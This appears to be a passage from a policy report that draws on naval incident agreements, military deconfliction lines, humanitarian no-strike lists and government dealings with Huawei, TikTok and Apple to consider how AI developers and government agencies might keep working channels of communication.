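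In March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, a US Army liaison officer in East Germany. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger responded by postponing that year's review from May to November. Neither navy was involved in the killing, so the episode shows that even a channel run by professionals depends on politicians who may want to use it to show anger. During the delay, the agreement's conduct rules still applied and the attachés could still exchange complaints. If the channel had consisted only of a yearly meeting, the two sides could not have used it for those six months.

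The reviews with Russia have had longer gaps since then, some lasting several years. They had resumed by 2016, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records one in Moscow in July 2018.

### The Black Sea collisions

The agreement covered only the high seas. In territorial waters, which by then extended up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage", which lets them cross as long as they do not threaten the coastal state's peace or security. The United States held that warships had this right too, and did not need to give notice or get permission. Soviet rules issued in 1983 allowed foreign warships through only on certain routes, none of them in the Black Sea. Since 1979 it had been US Navy policy to sail through waters where it thought a country was claiming too much.

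On 12 February 1988 the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* entered Soviet waters off Crimea. A Soviet frigate radioed the *Caron* that the Soviet side had orders to stop the violation, and that the "extreme measure is to strike your ship with one of ours". The *Caron* replied that it was engaged in innocent passage. About 15 minutes later, Soviet ships struck both vessels. The *Caron* lost some paint, and the *Yorktown* had minor hull damage and two damaged missile canisters. Both continued on their way. *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves, 1993) describes the incident from the ships' own messages.

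Each side knew exactly what the other intended. The Soviet ships gave a clear warning and then carried it out, and the CIA thought the Soviet political leadership had almost certainly approved the collisions. Better radio procedures would not have prevented the collisions, because the two governments disagreed about the law.

One part of that disagreement was a translation problem. The English text of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a coastal state impose sea lanes where the safety of navigation makes them necessary. The State Department discovered that the Russian text could also be read as allowing them whenever the state found them necessary. This explained how Soviet lawyers had reached their position, but the two governments still had to agree on which reading to follow.

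The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over innocent passage outside the incidents-at-sea agreement, in talks between specialists on the law of the sea. On 23 September 1989, Secretary of State James Baker and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a joint statement in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. It confirmed the American position that all warships have the right of innocent passage without notice or permission. The United States assured the Soviet Union that it no longer had any reason to send warships through Soviet waters just to assert that right. Aceves found no further American incursions into Soviet waters in the Black Sea.

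The yearly review may have helped. At the 1988 meeting a Soviet admiral called the American operations "unnecessarily provocative". According to McKinney, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who represented the United States, agreed and afterwards recommended that his government back off. But the State Department believed that the Soviets had begun to negotiate seriously only because of pressure from the February operation. If so, the review at most made a compromise easier.

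The 1989 statement also contains a rule that would suit developers and agencies. A state that doubts whether a ship's passage is innocent must tell the ship why and give it a reasonably short time to explain itself or correct its conduct. By Anthropic's account, the June ultimatum gave the company neither a reason nor time to respond.

Under a separate US–Soviet agreement of June 1989 on dangerous military activities, a side that detected interference with its command networks could tell the other. If the other side found that its own activities were the cause, it had to end them quickly, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). The complaining side did not first have to prove who was responsible. A similar rule would be useful when an agency suspects that a developer's AI agents are probing its systems,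 since the developer can check its own logs much faster than the agency can trace the traffic.

### Why the US–China version is weaker

Eleven of America's NATO allies signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The United States and China built what looks like a similar arrangement in stages. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up yearly confidential talks. The Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded too much like the Cold War. In April 2014, twenty-one Pacific navies, including theirs, endorsed a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which includes signals for ships to use. That November the two countries' defence ministers signed a memorandum with rules of behaviour, including one against aiming weapons to simulate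 an attack, and they added rules for aircraft in 2015.

| | US–Soviet agreement of 1972 | US–China arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the commitment | The two governments | The two defence ministries |
| Agreed signals | Within a year | 16 years after the first agreement |
| Yearly meetings | Went ahead after Afghanistan; six months late in 1985 | Stopped several times when Beijing cut military contacts |
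| Source of most trouble | Warships and military aircraft | Often civilian vessels |
| Views on the law of the sea | Mostly shared | Opposed on surveillance near the coast |

The 2014 rules seem to have done some good. Marine Link reported that US military officials credited them with helping to prevent a repeat of two especially dangerous encounters in 2013 and 2014, but it noted that the rules have no enforcement mechanism. The 1972 agreement had no penalties either, so the lack of penalties cannot explain the difference between the two.

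The disagreement over law probably matters most. Under the law of the sea, a country's exclusive economic zone extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. China claims that it may forbid foreign military surveillance there, and the United States maintains that such surveillance is lawful. The dispute resembles the one over the Black Sea, but it covers most of the waters where the two navies meet. Fear of an accident may help China keep the Americans away, and in 2023 Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the region, said he believed Chinese units had orders to be more aggressive. The two sides also disagree about what counts as safe. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* notes that China regards some intercepts as professional that the United States calls unsafe.

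The rules also do not cover many of the people involved. On 8 March 2009, three Chinese government vessels and two cargo ships surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable it was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced an emergency halt. Pedrozo found that between 2005 and 2009 most of the harassment came from China's oceanographic and fisheries agencies, which did not answer to its defence ministry. An agreement between navies would not have bound those agencies, just as a developer's arrangement with the Pentagon would not bind the Commerce Department.

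Publicity has also made things harder. Each side now often learns of an alleged offence through social media. Winkler argues in his article for the U.S. Naval Institute that after the United States publicized a Chinese fighter's close approach to a B-52 bomber in 2023, any Chinese admiral became unlikely ever to admit to bad flying in a similar case.

Winkler suggests that the American and Chinese presidents should approve a new agreement, because Chinese leaders have repeatedly ordered their defence ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan, and a president's commitment might make the talks harder to suspend. The ministry had also left American calls unanswered in past crises. Pedrozo argued in 2012 against any such agreement, partly because it would raise the prestige of China's navy. But prestige seems to have made Soviet admirals so keen to protect the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo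 also objected that China would use the negotiations to demand that American ships and aircraft stay farther away, which is harder to answer.

McKinney proposes a bargain like the one at Jackson Hole, in which China would accept the American view of the law and the United States would quietly stop demonstrating it. The Soviet Union found the principle easier to accept because its global fleet needed the same freedom of passage. China's interests may be moving the same way, since Chinese warships now appear more often in European waters, according to SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023).

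In November 2023 President Xi promised President Biden that China would reopen its military channels with the United States. The maritime talks resumed in 2024 and continued in 2025, but the two countries still disagree about whether American ships and aircraft may carry out surveillance off China's coast.

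## When does deconfliction prevent harm, and when does the warning fail to arrive?

The American and Soviet navies could leave many of their complaints for a yearly meeting. But over Syria, American and Russian aircraft bombed different enemies in the same small airspace, so the two militaries had to speak many times a day on a deconfliction line to keep their aircraft apart. Aid organizations, which are unarmed, use a similar system to tell armies where their hospitals and convoys are.

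### A telephone in Qatar

Russia began its air campaign in support of President Bashar al-Assad on 30 September 2015. US defence officials were furious that Moscow had given them only a vague warning about an hour earlier, The Jordan Times reported. On 20 October the two governments signed a memorandum on air safety. According to the Department of War, it covered professional conduct in the air and the radio frequencies crews should use, and it created a working group to deal with problems. It also set up a telephone line on the ground as a backup if crews had trouble reaching each other in flight. The Pentagon kept the text secret at Moscow's request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US, Russia Sign Flight Agreement*.

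The agreement was deliberately narrow. Derechos' *U.S., Russia sign memorandum on safe flight operations over Syria* (2015) reports that the two sides did not share intelligence or targets, and that a Pentagon spokesman stressed that the United States still disagreed with Russia's strategy. When the United States struck Syrian government sites in April 2018, it used the deconfliction phone line beforehand only to clear the airspace. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said, "We did not coordinate targets or any planning with the Russians" (*The United States used its de-confliction phone line with Russia*).

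The American end of the line was a telephone at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. By October 2017 the Americans were using it to speak to the Russians 15 to 20 times a day, The Washington Times (2017) reported. A separate cell dealt with ground forces, and generals called each other about larger movements. The Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022), a first-hand account from that cell, describes a call in which the Russian commander, Sergey Surovikin, told his American counterpart about an offensive towards the city of Deir ez-Zor. The two sides had already agreed that Russian forces would stay west of the Euphrates and American forces east of it, with some exceptions. A river makes a good boundary because a commander can see when someone crosses it without relying on what the other side says.

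On 7 April 2017, the United States used the line to warn Russia before firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base where Russian personnel worked. The strike was a response to a chemical attack. The warning probably also gave the Syrians time to move people and aircraft, which the United States accepted to avoid killing Russians. Russia suspended the memorandum in protest at the strike, although the line had protected its troops. The two countries restored the arrangement in May.

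### Russia disowns the attackers

On the night of 7 February 2018, between 300 and 500 pro-Assad fighters attacked a position near Khasham, east of the Euphrates, where American advisers were with the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia. The Americans had watched the attackers gather for a week and had reminded Russian officers over the deconfliction line who was at the position. When the shelling began they called again, and they approved air strikes only after those calls. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, gave this account in US Central Command's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018). He said the line was open before, during and after the battle and that the conversations were professional.

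The Russian liaison officer replied that the troops were not his, according to The Defense Post. Defense Secretary James Mattis also said the Russians had denied having forces there, Small Wars Journal reported. But many of the attackers worked for a Russian military contractor. The Pentagon estimated the strikes, which lasted more than three hours, killed about 100 people. Mike Pompeo, then the CIA director, later spoke of "a couple hundred Russians".

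The American warning reached the right government in good time, but the Russian officers who received it either could not stop the attack or chose not to. Their denial was still useful to both governments, because the Americans learned from it that they could return fire without hitting Russia's regular army. The line did not protect the men on the ground, but US officials said it had removed any chance of a direct fight between the two countries' regular forces, according to Good Morning America.

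Russia had some influence over such fighters. In March 2018, another group that included Russian mercenaries moved too close to American-backed forces near Deir ez-Zor. According to *Russian mercenaries taken out by the US Army*, Dunford contacted Russia's top officer and both sides drew back. Sputnik (2018) reported that Mattis attributed this to "the Russian direction" given to pro-government forces. Dunford's rank may have been decisive, or the deaths in February may have made everyone more careful.

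### One minute's notice

Israel had its own line to Russia, set up in 2015, which helped it attack Iranian and Hezbollah targets in Syria without hitting Russians. On 17 September 2018 Israeli jets struck near Latakia. CSIS's *Syrian Air Defenses Shoot Down Russian Aircraft* describes how a Syrian air-defence crew fired back but hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane, killing all 15 people aboard.

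The two militaries disagree about when the warning came. Russia said it came one minute before the strike, too late for the plane to escape, according to MPR News' *Russia blames Israel for shooting down of plane off Syria* (2018). An Israeli military source said it came much earlier, according to Russian Aviation's *IDF source claims Israel warned Russia much earlier than minute before airstrike* (2018). Russia's defence ministry also complained that the Israeli officer had confused the Russian words for north and west and so named the wrong area, according to a summary of its briefing by the blog Romeo Squared (2018). In the same summary, the ministry said Israel had used the line only 25 times, usually after the strike had begun. CSIS puts the number of Israeli sorties at more than 200, so Israel may have given no notice of most of them, though the two figures may not cover the same period.

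Israel Hayom's *Russia blames Israel entirely for plane shot down over Syria* (2018) reported that Russia's defence ministry blamed Israel entirely, whereas President Putin had spoken of a chain of tragic accidents. Neither put much blame on the Syrian crew that fired the missile. That crew was not on the hotline between Israel and Russia, so to save the plane, Russian officers had to understand the Israeli message, find out which of their aircraft were nearby, then move the plane or stop their ally from firing at it. At 600 kilometres an hour, a plane covers 10 kilometres in a minute, far less than the Syrian missile's range of well over 100.

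Israel had an obvious reason to warn Russia late. Russia was Assad's ally, so an early warning might have reached the people Israel was about to bomb. A security agency testing a developer's defences has a similar problem. If it gives notice too early or to too many people, the developer's staff will be ready and the results will be worthless.

### The hospital on the no-strike list

The United States, Russia and Israel could all hurt one another, so each had a reason to take the others' calls seriously. An aid organization can only tell an army where its people are and ask it not to shoot. The UN's humanitarian office also calls this deconfliction, according to Security Council Report's *May 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020).

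The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. On 29 September 2015, as Taliban and government forces fought over the city, MSF emailed the hospital's coordinates to the US Department of Defense, the US Army in Kabul and two Afghan ministries. American representatives confirmed that they had received the coordinates and passed them on, according to an internal review by MSF (2015). An American gunship fired on the hospital's main building in the early hours of 3 October, and MSF later counted 42 dead.

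US investigators agreed that MSF had supplied the correct coordinates and that the military had entered them in its no-strike database. But the aircrew could not readily consult the database in flight, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, told reporters that November that the crew had taken off in a hurry without its no-strike information. The crew was looking for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away, and the hospital roughly matched that building's description. A minute before firing, the crew sent its headquarters the hospital's coordinates as its target. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched.

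MSF had done everything required of it, and the warning reached a headquarters that could have stopped the attack, but nobody compared the two sets of coordinates.

At 2:19 am, MSF's Kabul office called Resolute Support, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan, to try to stop the attack. The Americans say the gunship had started firing at 2:08 and stopped at about 2:38, after the news had passed through several levels of command. MSF says the strikes went on for about an hour, until 3:00 or 3:15. It logged a text message from Resolute Support at 2:52, "I'm sorry to hear that, I still do not know what happened", and another at 2:59, "I'll do my best, praying for you all". If MSF's times are right, the attack was still going on when both messages were sent, whereas the American times put the first message about 14 minutes after the firing stopped.

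The two sides also disagree about how visible the hospital was. The investigators said it had no internationally recognized medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night. MSF had put two flags on the roof and kept the lights on when most of the city was dark. Both accounts may be accurate, since a flag is hard to see from a gunship at night.

The US military considered 16 service members for discipline, and Campbell concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict. He did not call the attack a war crime, because the crew did not know it was firing on a hospital.

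### The UN list in north-west Syria

The UN kept a list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites in north-west Syria and gave their coordinates to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition. After attacks on listed sites in 2019, Secretary-General António Guterres set up a board of inquiry. UN News (2020) reported that he published a summary of the board's confidential report on 6 April 2020 and said the warring parties had failed in their duty to spare such sites.

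The board examined attacks between 28 April and 28 July 2019 on seven sites, including four health facilities and a school. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect says the board found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out five of the attacks. The Garden Island lists four as highly probable and a fifth as "plausible". The board thought an opposition group had probably carried out another attack, on a Palestinian refugee camp.

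The inquiry had serious limits. Syria did not reply to repeated requests to visit, according to Courthouse News, and the board did not name Russia. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* argues that the inquiry's worst omission was the UN's own role. Some of the data was poor. The New York Times reported in December 2019 that relief groups had submitted some locations incorrectly and that the UN had only recently set up a unit to check them.

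The point of failure is harder to identify in Syria than in Kunduz. An attacker may have had the wrong coordinates. Russia may not have passed the list on to Syrian commanders, who probably depended on Russia for it. Or commanders may have known exactly what they were hitting. The last explanation seems likely for at least some of the attacks, because so many strikes on hospitals are hard to explain as clerical errors. Correct coordinates protect a hospital only if the people who receive them want to avoid hitting it, and anyone else can use them to target it. Russia left the arrangement in June 2020.

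### The convoy in Gaza

World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, coordinated its convoy of 1 April 2024 closely with Israeli officials. Israeli drone strikes killed seven of its team that night, including an Australian, Zomi Frankcom. The Australian government asked Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to assess Israel's response. His report, DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), traces how the convoy's plan passed from one office to the next.

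The charity used an agreed template to list its route, vehicles and staff, with photographs. An Israeli liaison office translated the approved plan and sent it to the army's Southern Command. Southern Command distributed the details of the convoy's movements in a separate annex, several hours after the main order. Neither the brigade watching the convoy nor the brigade's drone operator received those details.

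During the journey, a local guard on one of the aid trucks fired into the air, and brigade officers concluded that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. They contacted the liaison office, which could not reach the convoy but eventually reached the charity's headquarters in the United States. Staff there sent a WhatsApp message to a worker who had gone ahead to the warehouse, who replied that the guards had "fake guns". The staff said they would deal with the guns once the job was finished. These exchanges seem to have continued after the first missiles hit.

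Meanwhile, the brigade had asked for permission to attack the escort vehicles outside the warehouse. Higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close, and the division commander banned further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. When the charity's three cars drove away, brigade staff decided the situation had changed and they could now attack. The drone operator also thought someone had put a gun into one of the cars, but Michigan Public (2024) reported that it was apparently only a bag. The armed guards had left in a different vehicle. The strikes hit all three cars within four minutes, and survivors from the first car moved to the second, then survivors from the second moved to the third.

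World Central Kitchen called the strikes a direct attack, said that everybody in the Israeli military had known its movements, and asked for an independent international investigation. The Israeli military called the strikes a grave mistake. Binskin, who watched the full drone footage without sound, concluded that the soldiers had not knowingly attacked the charity. The liaison office and Southern Command did know the charity's movements, but that information did not reach the officers who chose the targets. The military did not mention this breakdown in its public statement four days after the strikes (IDF, 2024).

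Binskin thinks live contact between the liaison office and the aid workers would probably have cleared up the confusion. But besides the plan, the convoy's safety also depended on the division commander, who had to approve the strikes and had already forbidden them. A phone call would have given the brigade another reason to hold fire, but the brigade had already disregarded an order to do so.

### The contact and the person who decides

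| Case | Who received the warning | Who fired or ordered the attack | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khasham | Russian officers | Commanders of the pro-Assad force | Russia disowned the force |
| Il-20 | Russian officers | A Syrian air-defence crew | Short notice, by Russia's account |
| Kunduz | US officials, who listed the site | The gunship crew and the ground commander | Nobody matched the target to the list |
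| North-west Syria | Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition | Mostly unnamed Syrian or allied forces | Not established; probably a decision to strike in some cases |
| Gaza convoy | The liaison office and Southern Command | Brigade staff | The plan stopped short of the brigade, which also disregarded an order |

In none of these cases did the person who received the warning also decide whether to fire. An acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that a warning will work. MSF, for example, had confirmations from two parts of the US military. Similarly, a developer that reports a flaw to government testers and gets a reply should not assume that the official drafting an order against it will ever see the report. It would be safer for the agency to require that official to look up the company's recent reports before signing, so that the warning doesn't depend on someone remembering to forward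 it.

The weaker side also needs to reach someone who can stop an action already under way. MSF called and texted people in Kabul and Washington, and most of them could only pass the message on. Anthropic had better access than MSF and spoke to senior officials on the afternoon of the June shutdown, but it still could not get the order delayed.

The stronger side has less reason to maintain the system because it suffers less when the system fails. The United States and Russia each answered the telephone partly because they feared what the other might do. An army that ignores a charity's message risks only what courts, allies or its own commanders impose afterwards. After the Gaza strikes, the Israeli chief of staff dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others within days, under pressure from several governments whose citizens had died. Developers are better placed than aid workers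 because they can sue and can usually recover from a mistaken order.

The weaker side also has duties. World Central Kitchen did not know that its contractor's guards were armed, and nobody could reach its workers in the convoy when it became urgent to ask about them. A developer that wants an agency to ask before acting needs staff who can answer at night and who know what its contractors and resellers are doing.

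Sometimes the developer is the one with the power to act. An agency that tests a model through undercover accounts may give the developer a list of them. The list is useless if it stays with the developer's government-relations team while an abuse analyst bans the accounts. But the test becomes less realistic as more analysts see the list. The developer could have its banning software check the list and refer any match to one cleared employee, who would decide what to do.

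### The incidents that nobody counted

Defenders of these lines can fairly object that disasters are investigated, while the clashes a call prevents go unrecorded. At 15 to 20 calls a day, the Americans and Russians would have spoken between about 5,500 and 7,300 times a year. If one call in a thousand prevented a clash, the line prevented five to seven a year. If one in a hundred thousand did, it prevented roughly one every 14 to 18 years. Either rate would justify the cost of the line, but nobody knows which is closer to the actual rate.

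Some direct evidence shows that deconfliction can prevent harm. The clearest case is the clash that Dunford and his Russian counterpart prevented in March 2018, because the armed groups were already too close together and then withdrew. The April 2017 warning probably saved Russian lives. Even the Gaza case includes a partial success. Higher command refused the first request to attack because it knew an aid convoy was there, which probably saved the people around the trucks.

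A researcher could test whether the UN deconfliction list protects hospitals by comparing how often attackers hit listed hospitals and similar unlisted ones. The comparison could mislead, because the hospitals in most danger may have been the most likely to join the list, or the most likely to stay off it for fear of revealing their location.

Deconfliction's uncounted successes are a good reason to keep a channel open, but they do not show how far anyone should rely on it. People take risks because they believe a warning has reached the right person. Two days before the attack on MSF's hospital in Kunduz, a UN liaison officer advised MSF to stay within the coordinates it had given to all sides. On the night of the attack, more than 100 staff and patients' relatives were sleeping in the hospital's basement.

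Developers and agencies could test whether their warnings arrive before a disaster happens. They could send an unannounced practice notice and, the next morning, ask the official who signs the orders whether they have seen it.

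## What happened when governments kept regular channels with companies?

The main objection to the military comparisons is that hotlines and naval agreements are between equals. Washington could only make requests of Moscow, whereas a government can give a company orders, and the company can sue the government.

This inequality weakens a channel in some ways. An agency that dislikes a company's answers can stop talking and use its legal powers. The company also has more reason to fear being honest, because the officials who hear about its mistakes may later cite them as grounds for a ban. But inequality also makes other channels possible. Huawei let British-cleared engineers examine its software because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain, whereas the Soviet Navy would never have let American engineers spend ten years taking apart its missile cruisers.

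### Huawei's evaluation centre

In November 2010, Huawei, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that already supplied British phone and broadband networks, opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine its products for security weaknesses. British officials feared that China's government might use the company's equipment to spy on those networks or disrupt them. Huawei owned and paid for the laboratory, but the staff there needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

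In June 2013, the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, a laboratory staffed by Huawei, could be independent of the company's headquarters. It wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff, or at least wanted stronger oversight, according to the UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The government chose stronger oversight, and from early 2014 a board supervised the centre. Its chair was Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, who later ran the agency's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments and from phone companies such as BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

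When the centre's engineers found a flaw, their rule was to tell the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If the flaw was of national significance, they could delay giving Huawei the full details while British operators protected their networks. They used this delay in 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

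That year the centre, with about 40 staff, completed 42 product evaluations. The engineers kept finding basic errors, such as default login details and memory faults in software that outsiders could reach. Huawei fixed critical flaws in its broadband equipment but introduced another major one in the process. It had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board saw no convincing evidence of lasting change and could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

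The board included Huawei executives, and its report was unanimous. According to the report, the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Without years of access to the code, British officials would have had much more trouble telling poor engineering from sabotage. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Boss* reports that Martin had already argued that an earlier downgrade of the board's assurance, in July 2018, showed the arrangement was "proving its worth".

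The channel was much better at finding problems than at getting Huawei to solve them. After the NCSC found that Huawei was relying on an outdated operating system, the company and the networks took 18 months to begin replacing it. By December 2019 they had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards. The engineers in Banbury could not rewrite Huawei's products, and the board had no say over what phone companies bought.

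### Why Britain excluded Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei a limited role in the country's 5G network. It barred high-risk suppliers from the most sensitive parts of the network and capped their share of the access network, which connects devices to phone masts, at 35%. On 14 July the National Security Council banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered the removal of all existing equipment by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

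The board had no part in either decision. The change was in American policy. On 15 May the United States had restricted the supply of chips that Huawei designed using American technology. The evaluation centre was legally part of Huawei UK, which was on the US list of restricted companies, so the new rule also threatened to stop Huawei from sending the centre's examiners the designs and software they needed.

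The NCSC worked on moving the centre into a separate company, but that would not have solved the larger problem of the American sanctions. Huawei could defy them, which it said it would not do, or the United States could relent, which the NCSC thought unlikely. Otherwise, Huawei could fit general-purpose chips into equipment designed around its own, or try to make chips without American tools, which would normally take decades. Either approach would have produced hurriedly redesigned equipment that a small laboratory might never be able to vouch for.

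Martin later told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the sanctions "blew the mitigation model apart" (*Oral evidence*, 2021). He acknowledged that Parliament might have rejected the January policy even without the sanctions, because many members objected on ethical grounds to doing business with China. Two weeks before the ban, Defence Secretary Ben Wallace told the Defence Sub-Committee that the government wanted to remove high-risk suppliers over time (*Oral evidence*, 2020). The sanctions may therefore have affected when Huawei was excluded more than whether it was.

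The channel still made the exclusion less abrupt. The NCSC understood the existing equipment well enough to leave it running for years, and the phone companies had until 2027 to replace it. In 2022 the government sent draft legal orders to Huawei and 35 network operators and gave them a month to comment. It then narrowed one restriction to exempt antennas with almost no active electronics. Osborne Clarke's *Telecoms* (2022) notes that the government also postponed the deadline for removing Huawei from core networks, from January to December 2023.

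The UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) cites four of the board's reports as evidence that Huawei's products were a security risk. For a company deciding how candid to be, this is the most worrying part of the story. Huawei replied that it faced more scrutiny than other suppliers, and that the government had not shown its products were any worse. RUSI's *The UK’s New Way on Huawei* agrees that Britain may have examined Huawei more closely than anyone else.

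If Huawei and a competitor each had 100 flaws, and the centre found 60 of Huawei's while ordinary testing found 15 of the competitor's, Huawei would look four times as bad. The NCSC took this problem into account when reported flaws rose sharply in 2019, attributing the rise to better detection and some badly written components rather than a general decline in quality. The government also had reasons for the ban unrelated to the number of flaws, including Chinese laws that can compel companies to help the state. Still, an AI developer that opens its models to government testers while its competitors do not could look the least secure because the testers would record only its flaws.

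### TikTok's ninety pages

TikTok tried to avoid a ban by negotiating a contract with the US government. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of businesses that operate in the United States and can approve them with conditions. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based video app with many American users, and the committee began reviewing that purchase in 2019. President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business in August 2020, but the order never took effect, and talks continued under President Biden.

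By August 2022, TikTok and the US government had a draft security agreement of about 90 pages. Under it, Oracle, a US cloud company, would have held Americans' data and inspected the app's code. The government could have suspended the app in the United States if TikTok broke certain obligations. TikTok told the D.C. Circuit that it had spent more than $2 billion on the protections, some of which it built before any agreement was signed.

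TikTok's lawyers said the committee then "ceased any substantive negotiations", the Dayton Daily News reported. The company said it repeatedly asked why and got no real answer until March 2023, when officials insisted on a sale without explaining what was wrong with the draft.

The Justice Department (2024) argued in a court brief that the draft agreement could not have worked, because officials could not monitor compliance closely enough and did not trust ByteDance to comply when nobody was watching. TikTok's software had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle estimated would take three years to review, and the company changed it constantly. The power to suspend the app would have deterred only violations that somebody was likely to detect.

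Britain's experience with Huawei partly supports that argument, since nine years of inspection had produced only limited assurance. But the NCSC had considered this good enough to keep Huawei's equipment in use. The American agencies were less willing to accept the remaining risk, and more meetings would probably not have persuaded them. However, they could have told TikTok much sooner, instead of staying silent for seven months while the company worked on a contract that the government had apparently given up on.

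Congress then took over from the committee, passing a law in April 2024 that gave ByteDance about nine months to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the law that December in *TikTok v. Garland*. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains that the majority assumed the strictest test for limits on free speech applied and found the law narrow enough to pass it. A brief from the Liberty Justice Center (2024), whose signatories included a former Justice Department lawyer responsible for its work on the committee, noted that the judges had called the negotiations "extensive". The record before the Supreme Court (2024) included a redacted copy of the draft agreement, but the justices unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025.

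TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day that weekend. President Trump, back in office, then repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged a sale. In January 2026 a new, mostly American-owned company took over TikTok's US data and security. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and the Emirati company MGX, each took 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Oracle's job of guarding data and checking code was much the same as in the 2022 draft.

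Some of the work on the 90-page draft was therefore useful, but the deal also required changes of ownership that the committee's staff could not have negotiated with TikTok alone. China's government had to consent because its export rules had covered recommendation algorithms like TikTok's since 2020. Two presidents, Congress and China's government all had more power over the outcome than the people who wrote the draft.

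### Apple, the FBI and a question nobody asked

The FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple reached court partly because one FBI office had not spoken to another, although it looked like a conflict of principle between a company and a government.

On 2 December 2015, attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The next day the FBI seized the work iPhone of one attacker, Syed Rizwan Farook. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Apple kept staff on call around the clock to answer law-enforcement requests, and it gave the FBI the data it held and sent engineers to advise. But the FBI had already asked Farook's employer, the county government, to reset the password of his online account, which stopped the phone from making a new backup that Apple could have handed over. FBI director James Comey later told Congress that the reset was a mistake. Calling Apple first might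 have prevented the mistake, though the FBI maintained that a backup would not have contained everything on the phone.

On 16 February 2016, prosecutors obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock the phone by writing software to disable its protections. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other customers and that the order would set a precedent. The FBI said its request covered only one phone. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI another method. A week later, the FBI had gained access to the phone, and the government asked the court to withdraw the order.

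The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) explains what had gone wrong. The FBI's forensic unit, which mostly worked on criminal cases, was responsible for unlocking the phone. A senior engineer in the unit asked around informally for help and kept no record of whom he asked. His chief asked only whether he had checked with "everybody", and he said he had.

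The chief of the FBI's hacking unit, which had close ties to outside contractors, said nobody had asked him for help. He also believed that longstanding policy kept his classified tools out of criminal cases. At a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the prosecutors went to court, he heard a colleague ask for "any kind of solution" and began calling contractors. He knew one contractor had finished almost 90% of a method but had put it aside for other work. That contractor completed it by 16 March.

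That took about five weeks. If the hacking unit had called the contractor when the FBI seized the phone, and the work had gone at the same pace, the method would have been ready in early January, well before anyone went to court. This is a best case, because the contractor may have had more left to do in December. The FBI disputed that there was any delay, saying the contractor had developed the method on its own initiative. The inspector general found this inconsistent with the testimony of the hacking unit's chief, which two other officials supported.

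Some people at the FBI also seem to have wanted the lawsuit. The forensic unit's chief admitted he was frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go forward, and complained to his colleague about bringing in the contractor. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, described the phone as the "poster child" for the bureau's wider campaign against encryption it could not break. She worried that the unit's chief had kept quiet about a solution to win a ruling. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing capability, and concluded that Comey's testimony to Congress was accurate when he gave it.

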